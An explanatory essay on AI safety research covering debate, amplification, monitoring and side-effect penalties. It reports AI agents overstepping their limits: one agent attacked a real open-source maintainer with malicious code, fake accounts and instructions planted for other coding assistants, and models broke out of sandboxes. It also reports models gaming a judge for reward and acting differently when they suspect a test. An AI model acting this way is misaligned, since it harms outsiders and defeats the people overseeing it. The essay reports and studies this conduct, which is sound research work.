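Suppose an AI writes a report of 5,000 sentences, one of which contains a disastrous mistake. A careful expert who read that sentence would recognise the mistake, but nobody has time to read the whole report. If the expert reads 50 sentences chosen at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this kind of problem, in which people can judge the work but don't have time to check all of it. More money would solve it, and so would a helper who could point to the right sentence. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) still used an example of this kind, an AI that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars.

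Suppose the AI writes a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The judge could read every page and still not know whether the proof is right, so paying for more of the judge's time wouldn't help much. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts would make things worse, because it would learn which proofs look convincing, and the AI would then learn to write proofs like those.

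The cases are not sharply distinct, since the judge could spend ten years learning the mathematics, though that is too long to wait for one reward. A computer can check the proof if the AI writes it in a formal language, but no such checker exists for economic policy.

### Delegating the work

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hinted at the harder problem in one proposal, hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent assigns tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing the work. For example, the office robot's top-level agent might assign a sub-agent to clean the kitchen.

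According to a footnote, sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the person's. If the top-level agent rewards the kitchen agent for an empty sink, the kitchen agent can hide the dirty dishes in a cupboard. Delegation therefore saves the inspector's time but creates a second overseer with the same problem. Amodei and colleagues called this "an intriguing analogy" and did not pursue it.

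Amplification, the method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed two years later, also relies on delegation, but a person does the delegating. It works like this:

1. A person receives a question that is too big to answer directly, such as what the largest risks in a hundred-page design are.
2. The person splits it into smaller questions and puts each one to a copy of the AI.
3. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
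4. The AI learns to give that combined answer by itself, in one step.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI and a harder question.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns only from questions simple enough for the person to answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use its answers to handle slightly harder ones. If every question splits into three, then after five levels of splitting the AI's final answer rests on 243 of the simplest questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

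Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computing per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of them. But in all five tasks, a hand-written program took the place of a person. The experiment shows that the training loop is stable, but it doesn't test whether people can split up real questions, such as what interest rates should be.

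### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

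Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They leave out beaches, prices and everything else they don't dispute, so the debate can be short even when the full list of considerations is enormous.

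A counting problem shows how much a weak judge can check in this way. Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, which is one too many. The judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after at most 20 splits her false claim is about a single number, which the judge can test. If her total had been right, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

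Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the person with a fast computer program H. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q, and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement that the program accepts for every reply Bob could make. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the program answer harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the program to the right answer on every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

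Complexity theorists had known about this kind of power for decades. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that such a verifier can check anything in PSPACE, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied verifiers with two competing provers in 1997. Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in a few lines from a textbook result. Their contribution was to propose using the game to train AI, with a person as the verifier.

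Competition is necessary for this. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Shamir's theorem fails if the verifier has to rely on a "black box" such as human judgement, which it can consult but whose workings nobody can write down. Two competing provers make efficient checking possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also removed the 2018 theorem's unrealistic assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their version, a person makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the work is.

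Their result requires that people could have verified the work by extremely long reflection, so in theory it solves the problem of the long report. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over the incomprehensible proof in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check by logic without understanding its terms. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and wrote that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges.

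A dishonest debater can also cheat by breaking a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, and choosing them so that neither debater has enough computing power to find the wrong one. The honest debater then cannot show which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes reducing this problem with a protocol in which the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be true.

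### Debates with real judges

The only finished experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, the judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater could change its answer during the debate. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can learn to debate.

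Debate is difficult to test on harder questions, because researchers need to know whether the judge got the answer right. They usually pick questions that experts can answer and judges who know less than those experts. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues, building on an idea of Ajeya Cotra's, turned this into a general test called sandwiching, in which less knowledgeable people use an AI to try to match the experts.

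In early trials, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Debates worked better when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, both with human debaters (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and with AI ones (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is a serious limitation because the people who want to use debate are worried about AIs that reason better than the judge, whereas the debaters' advantage in the more successful trials was a hidden text they could quote.

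Carro and colleagues ran debates without hidden texts. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about little-known technologies such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were 507 non-experts and several AI models weaker than the debaters. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the technology.

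| Judges | What they saw | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People | One AI arguing for one claim | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| People, then asked about a related claim | Debate | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people with a weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

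A small p means that chance would seldom produce such a difference. People learned from the debates, and a single persuasive AI did not help them. But 58% is not much better than a coin toss, so it is a weak basis for training a powerful system. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims, but a p of 1.0 doesn't support that conclusion. In some of the groups that discussed the debate, outnumbered members gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

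The mixed results with AI judges matter more for practice, since companies would like to automate the judging. They also fit the results of a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the AI grew stronger.

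### Training with a critic

Those trials used debate to help a judge, but debate is meant to train the debaters. The best evidence on such training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to measure the results.

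In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both copies learned from their rewards, but the judge stayed the same throughout.

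Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while the share of problems it solved fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed 45% of a gap of only 4.7 points. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak, because a company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

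In early runs of this experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Capping critiques at 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. In a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026, the model solved more problems, but its critic learned to mislead the judge. Debate can evidently reduce reward hacking or introduce a new form of it, depending on how well the designers balance the two sides.

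A critic can help a model stronger than itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weak models improved stronger ones, both when the stronger models read the critiques and when they were trained on them. This is plausible, since a person who couldn't write a report may still notice that two of its figures are inconsistent.

Weak-to-strong training is simpler, because it involves no arguments. A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. That was far better than the weak model, though still short of what GPT-4 could do. *EnsemW2S* (2025) improved on such results by combining several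 weak models.

The method works when the strong model can already do the task and the labels only need to show it which task is wanted. Random mistakes in the labels then do little harm, but systematic ones are more dangerous because the strong model can learn them as if they were part of the task. If people consistently approve wrong proofs that look convincing, their mistakes are systematic.

### What laboratories use

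Frontier laboratories use models every day to grade answers during training, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and to monitor other models' behavior. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run internally, and that these monitors are often built from the developers' own models.

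OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gives the most detailed published account. It describes a system in layers. Simple detectors called activation probes inspect the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The checks that need few resources cover everything, and those that need more cover only what the earlier checks flag, much like the 2016 paper's chain from visible dirt to the inspector's verdict.

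OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the company to use the system to monitor all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Since September OpenAI has also monitored customers' use of GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools.

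Checking records of what AI agents did is mostly an oversight problem in the 2016 sense, because a trained person who read the record of an agent breaking into a server would usually recognise what had happened, but there is far too much to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI and spent about $400,000 on it. They then had to worry about whether the AI's account was accurate.

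Monitoring becomes more like the harder problem when misbehaviour is subtle or models get better at hiding it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, although it misbehaved less in tests. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

Debate and amplification are still at the research stage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI that does research from sabotaging its work with false results. The company would need evidence that the AI had become good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the AI would stay honest in use, and that the setting could tolerate some errors. The paper also identifies research problems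 to solve before such an argument could be convincing.

### Practice and credit

OpenAI uses automated monitoring at all three levels of practice. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, applies them to training and products, and can halt a run because of what they find. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Researchers also measure how well oversight works when people can't judge the work even after reading it, but there is little sign that companies require a good result.

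Amodei and colleagues named scalable oversight, but the two papers of 2018 deserve more credit for describing the harder problem to machine learning researchers. Christiano and Amodei, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, wrote both, each time with one co-author from outside that group. The two of them were therefore responsible for much of the change in what the term means.

They share the credit for proposing methods with Irving and Shlegeris, and with academic fields unrelated to AI risk. The theory behind debate comes from research on interactive proofs. Amplification closely follows Expert Iteration, a 2017 method for learning board games, but replaces the rules of the game with a person's way of splitting up questions.

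Most of the evidence on whether debate works came from people other than the paper's six authors, none of whom wrote the 2023 theorems, the 2026 study of human judges or Google DeepMind's training experiment. Carro and most of her colleagues work at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe, and they presented their study at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Engineers at the companies deserve the credit for using models as monitors, which they have so far needed mainly because there is too much for people to read.

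## Negative side effects

A side effect is harm to something the objective doesn't mention, such as a vase that an office robot breaks while doing its task. It differs from reward hacking because the system still completes the task, and from misuse because nobody wants the harm.

Amodei and colleagues attributed side effects to rewards that leave out everything except the task. If the reward depends only on the robot carrying a box across the room, the robot will break a vase to gain even a tiny advantage. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has walls, electrical sockets and many other things the robot could damage. They expected unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Since knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, they hoped that one general remedy would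 work for many robots.

### Putting a price on change

Suppose the robot earns 20 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, and the route around the vase takes 8. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot scores 15 on the direct route and 12 on the longer one, so it takes the direct route. Any penalty above 3 points makes the longer route better.

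To avoid listing every object, the designer could charge for any change to the room. The robot would then try to maximise

task reward − λ × d(s_t, s_0)

Here s_0 is the starting state of the room, s_t is its present state, d is the distance between them, and λ is the penalty for each unit of distance. In this example, d is the number of objects that have changed, including the box, which the robot has to move. If λ is 4, the robot scores 20 − 8 − 4 = 8 by going round and 20 − 5 − 8 = 7 by going straight. It therefore goes round and spares the vase, although nobody told it about vases. But if λ is above 12, both routes score below zero, so the robot stays where it is.

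Now a colleague comes in to take a chair to another room. The missing chair counts as a change, so the robot loses 4 points even though it never touched the chair. The robot can keep the colleague from taking the chair by standing in the doorway for two steps, which loses it only 2 points.

| What the robot does | Score if the penalty compares the room with its starting state | Score if the penalty compares it with what would have happened had the robot done nothing |
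|---|---|---|
| Goes round the vase and lets the colleague take the chair | 4 | 8 |
| Goes round the vase and blocks the doorway | 6 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot does better by stopping its colleague from taking the chair. Amodei et al. point out that such an agent would resist every source of change, including nature and other agents. They suggest comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The colleague would have taken the chair anyway, so the robot isn't penalized when the chair is gone, and keeping it there counts as interference.

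Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, for instance if the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. The paper's alternative is to start from a slow but safe way of doing the task and look for improvements. Either way, the result depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description gives the position of its blades, but not if it says only that the fan is on.

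### Learned penalties, influence and uncertainty

Engineers could train a penalty across many tasks instead of defining one. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. If the penalty's parameters were separate from the task's, engineers could move the penalty to a new robot. Amodei and colleagues thought a penalty that had proved safe on one task might be easier to trust on another.

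Another approach is to penalise the ability to cause harm. The robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One measure of an agent's influence is empowerment, the most information that its choice of actions can carry about what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Other researchers had often rewarded agents for empowerment, which leads the agents to pick up keys and avoid getting trapped. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising empowerment instead.

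They also explained why penalizing empowerment would not quite work. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent whose every move somebody writes down has maximum empowerment, because each action leaves a different record, though the notes may affect nothing else. A robot could even reduce its empowerment by smashing the vase, because it could no longer break it later.

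The designer could also leave the agent uncertain about the reward. The agent would start by assuming that a random change is more likely to be bad than good, so it would avoid large effects it had no reason to cause. This approach also needs a baseline for measuring change.

Other proposals would have the agent learn what the people around it want and avoid harming their interests, rather than treat change as bad in itself. If everybody likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. This approach was the least practical of the suggestions in 2016. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that understood people well enough were still a long way off.

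### Earlier work

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues link side effects to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in formal logic needs a description of what an action changes and also of everything it leaves alone, and writing all of that down is impractical. Avoiding side effects poses a similar problem, except that the designer has to describe what should stay the same rather than what will.

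In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) addressed side effects more directly. They worked on planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides the goal, so a robot told not to break vases would leave the box undelivered if it couldn't reach the other side without breaking one. A "restore" constraint does not override the goal, so the robot could move a chair out of the way but would have to put it back afterwards if it could. Planning programs already checked whether one step would undo another, and Weld and Etzioni extended that check to detect harm. Somebody still had to write the constraints, which is the work that Amodei and colleagues hoped to avoid.

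The penalty on impact came from the alignment community. In a 2012 forum post about an AI that makes paperclips, Stuart Armstrong imagined sending the AI's program down a wire, with a small chance that a random event would erase it on the way. The designer could then compare the futures expected with and without the erasure and penalise the difference. Because two futures never match in every detail, he suggested comparing a huge number of rough measures, such as each country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through each city.

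One reader objected that an AI trying to hold such measures steady would need enormous power over the world, which is the same problem as the robot in the doorway on a larger scale. Armstrong presented the idea as tentative and asked for help with the mathematics. He later developed it with Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They hoped that a good definition of low impact would keep even a very powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal was dangerous.

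Amodei and colleagues cite Armstrong's post, and their comparison with a robot that does nothing simplifies his comparison with an AI that was never created. Their contribution was to describe the problem using robots and vases instead of superintelligence, so that researchers could run experiments on it. They suggested starting with a toy world in which an agent moves a block past obstacles. The obstacles would be rearranged at random each time so that the agent could not memorise which ones to avoid.

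### Results in toy worlds

Researchers took up that suggestion within two years. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind separated two questions that earlier proposals had combined: what to compare the world with, and how to measure the difference.

For the first, they used a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at each moment with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes an incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose a robot earns points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing from the start, so a penalty based on that comparison treats the intact vase as a change. After collecting its points, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

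For the second, they asked how much the agent's action reduces what it can still bring about. The reachability of a state is

R = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state if it follows the plan π, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the robot pushes a chair aside and the same state is now seven steps away, its reachability drops to 0.48. If the robot breaks the vase, every state with an unbroken vase drops to 0. The penalty is the average drop over all states, so moving a chair costs little and breaking a vase costs a lot, without anyone ranking the two.

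Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that tried to keep the starting state reachable had an incentive to take the food away. Combining the stepwise baseline with relative reachability avoided all the bad incentives they tested for, while simpler combinations did not.

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces states with goals. The agent has a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and the penalty measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

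penalty = average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for that step. Because the formula counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need, which was the purpose of penalising empowerment. In the grid worlds, the extra goals did not have to resemble anything people care about, and randomly generated ones were enough.

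In 2019 Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, introduced a harder test called SafeLife. Its randomly generated levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and a separate score measures how much it disturbs the others. Agents trained only for points did their tasks well but caused large side effects. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single random extra goal. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

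That is a success for an idea that began as a forum post. But SafeLife is a grid with simple rules, and its designers could run each level without the agent to see what would have happened.

### What laboratories use instead

No frontier laboratory has published evidence that it trains its models with such a penalty. The closest equivalent is a term in the training of InstructGPT and many later models that penalises a model for writing too differently from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. This resembles the 2016 suggestion of starting from a safe way of acting, but it measures how unusual the model's words are, so a model could delete a database with a few ordinary words and incur little penalty.

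There are good reasons for the gap. When an agent sends emails and edits files, nobody can rerun the world without it or list all the world's possible states. Language models also made a simpler method possible. They are trained on a lot of text about what people object to, so a company can instruct them in ordinary language to avoid causing harm.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do, to take special care before destructive actions, and not to harm third parties on a user's behalf. The constitution contains no formula for impact. In a passage about tests, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

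Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A "dont-disturb" constraint has the same ordering. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

As a second safeguard, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before they change a file or run a command. This works as long as the user reads the requests. Somebody who has approved fifty harmless commands may well approve the next one without reading it, and many companies want agents that can work overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

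Laboratories also test for overreach, where a model goes beyond what its task permits. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three, in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

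This is a large improvement if the newer models behave the same way outside tests. Anthropic's reviewers found that in 43% of the transcripts from a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

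### The maintainer who was not part of the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave several models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran with some of their safeguards off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents had taken action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which had made 43 of the runs.

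In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

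This fits the definition of a side effect, since the harm would have fallen on someone the task did not mention. It was not misuse, because the institute had asked for an attack only on a simulated network. But it differs from the broken vase because Mythos 5 chose to deceive the maintainer as a means to its goal. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase, which it does only as a by-product of taking a shorter route.

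A penalty on impact should in principle cover both cases, since the fake accounts would not have existed if the agent had done nothing. But an agent has to estimate its impact from its own beliefs about the world. Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas" who belonged to the exercise, so a penalty based on its beliefs would have been very small.

In the institute's own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

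After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, if preparations count as attacks. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, so ignorance can't fully explain why it continued.

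Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported concluding that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. The researchers think training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they didn't have enough detail about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

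The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks are. Models worked on a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, and might resort to attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
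| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 scored zero mostly because it declined on principle, while GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it concluded that an attack would not work, so it might have attacked if the task had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

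The later Anthropic models appear to do far better than Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models had become more careful or had recognised the test.

### Did the 2016 agenda succeed?

Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers should often formalise a goal something like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In 2016 no system had enough common sense to follow such an instruction, so the researchers looked for mathematical substitutes. Ten years later, companies give their models nearly that instruction in plain English. The models' common sense comes mostly from training on enormous amounts of text and owes little to research on side effects.

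The agenda's methods have had little success outside toy worlds, but language models have gone a long way towards a general solution that doesn't need a separate rule for each side effect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deserves credit for identifying the need for such a solution, though it would be generous to credit it with the solution itself. Work remains, because in the July test Mythos 5 broke a constraint that it could state, and specifying the constraint better would not have fixed that.

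Anthropic, the UK institute and others now measure side effects, and companies use rules and permission prompts to limit them. There is little evidence that anyone requires a good result before a model is released. After the summer's incidents, in which cybersecurity tests reached real systems, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, but still released the model. The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, but this change does not restrict the release of models.

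Weld and Etzioni have the best claim to naming the problem for artificial agents, and Amodei and colleagues to naming it for modern machine learning. Armstrong deserves most of the credit for proposing a penalty on impact, and the groups around Krakovna and Turner for turning it into algorithms and showing that they work in small worlds. Academia and the alignment community are hard to separate here, since Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University who also wrote regularly on the alignment community's forums. Nobody can yet claim credit for using such a penalty at a frontier laboratory. Companies' own staff deserve the credit for the rules and prompts that were adopted, which are closer to Weld and Etzioni's written constraints of 1994 than to anything Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016.

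## Safe exploration

Exploration means taking actions that don't look best on current information to learn what they do. Suppose the office robot has learned a way of mopping that earns 10 points. Another way would earn 15, but the robot will never discover it unless it sometimes gives up a sure 10 points to try something else.

Common methods of exploration ignore danger. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally, perhaps one time in twenty, picks an action at random. An R-max agent assumes that anything unfamiliar is highly rewarding until it has tried it. In an Atari game the agent can only lose some points or take some damage, as Amodei and colleagues note, but a robot helicopter that explores the same way can fly into the ground.

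Rare dangers add up over a long training run. If each trial has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 trials is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

or about 99.995%. After only 1,000 trials it is already 63%. To keep the total risk over 10,000 trials below 1%, the designer would have to reduce the risk of each trial to about one in a million.

A robot may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it hasn't yet learned that this starts a fire. The reward function may already contain an enormous penalty for fires, but raising it wouldn't help, because the robot first receives the penalty after the fire has started. Avoiding side effects is a different problem, since a robot that breaks a vase may have correctly predicted the result.

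A learner often needs very little knowledge to avoid dangerous exploration. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them.

### Exploring with less risk

Engineers often prevent the worst accidents with a fixed rule. For example, a helicopter's program can override the agent and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues therefore described six kinds of more general methods.

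Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent tries to maximise. Suppose dry mopping always earns 10 points, while wet mopping usually earns 12 but has a 1% chance each day of ruining the floor, which scores −150. Wet mopping averages 10.38, so an ordinary agent, which maximises its average score, prefers it. An agent that judges each method by its worst outcome chooses dry mopping. So does one that subtracts a hundredth of the variance, which lowers wet mopping's score to about 7.8. But the agent has to know that wet mopping can ruin the floor, and it has a 37% chance of wet mopping for its first 100 days without this happening.

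Demonstrations reduce the need to explore. An expert shows the agent how to do the task, and the agent then tries only small departures from the demonstration. In a simulator, the agent can crash repeatedly without doing real damage, though no simulator captures everything. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting an agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world.

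In bounded exploration, the agent may take any action within a region where people can recover from even its worst one. A quadcopter high above the ground can try strange manoeuvres because a person or another program has time to rescue it. A related method uses a trusted fallback policy, such as a controller that already flies safely. The agent may dive as long as that controller could still pull out of the dive. Both methods require knowing or predicting where the safe region ends.

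The agent can also ask a person before it does something risky. Besides the shortage of human attention, Amodei and colleagues saw two difficulties. The agent must judge for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, since a car on a motorway, for example, can't simply stop.

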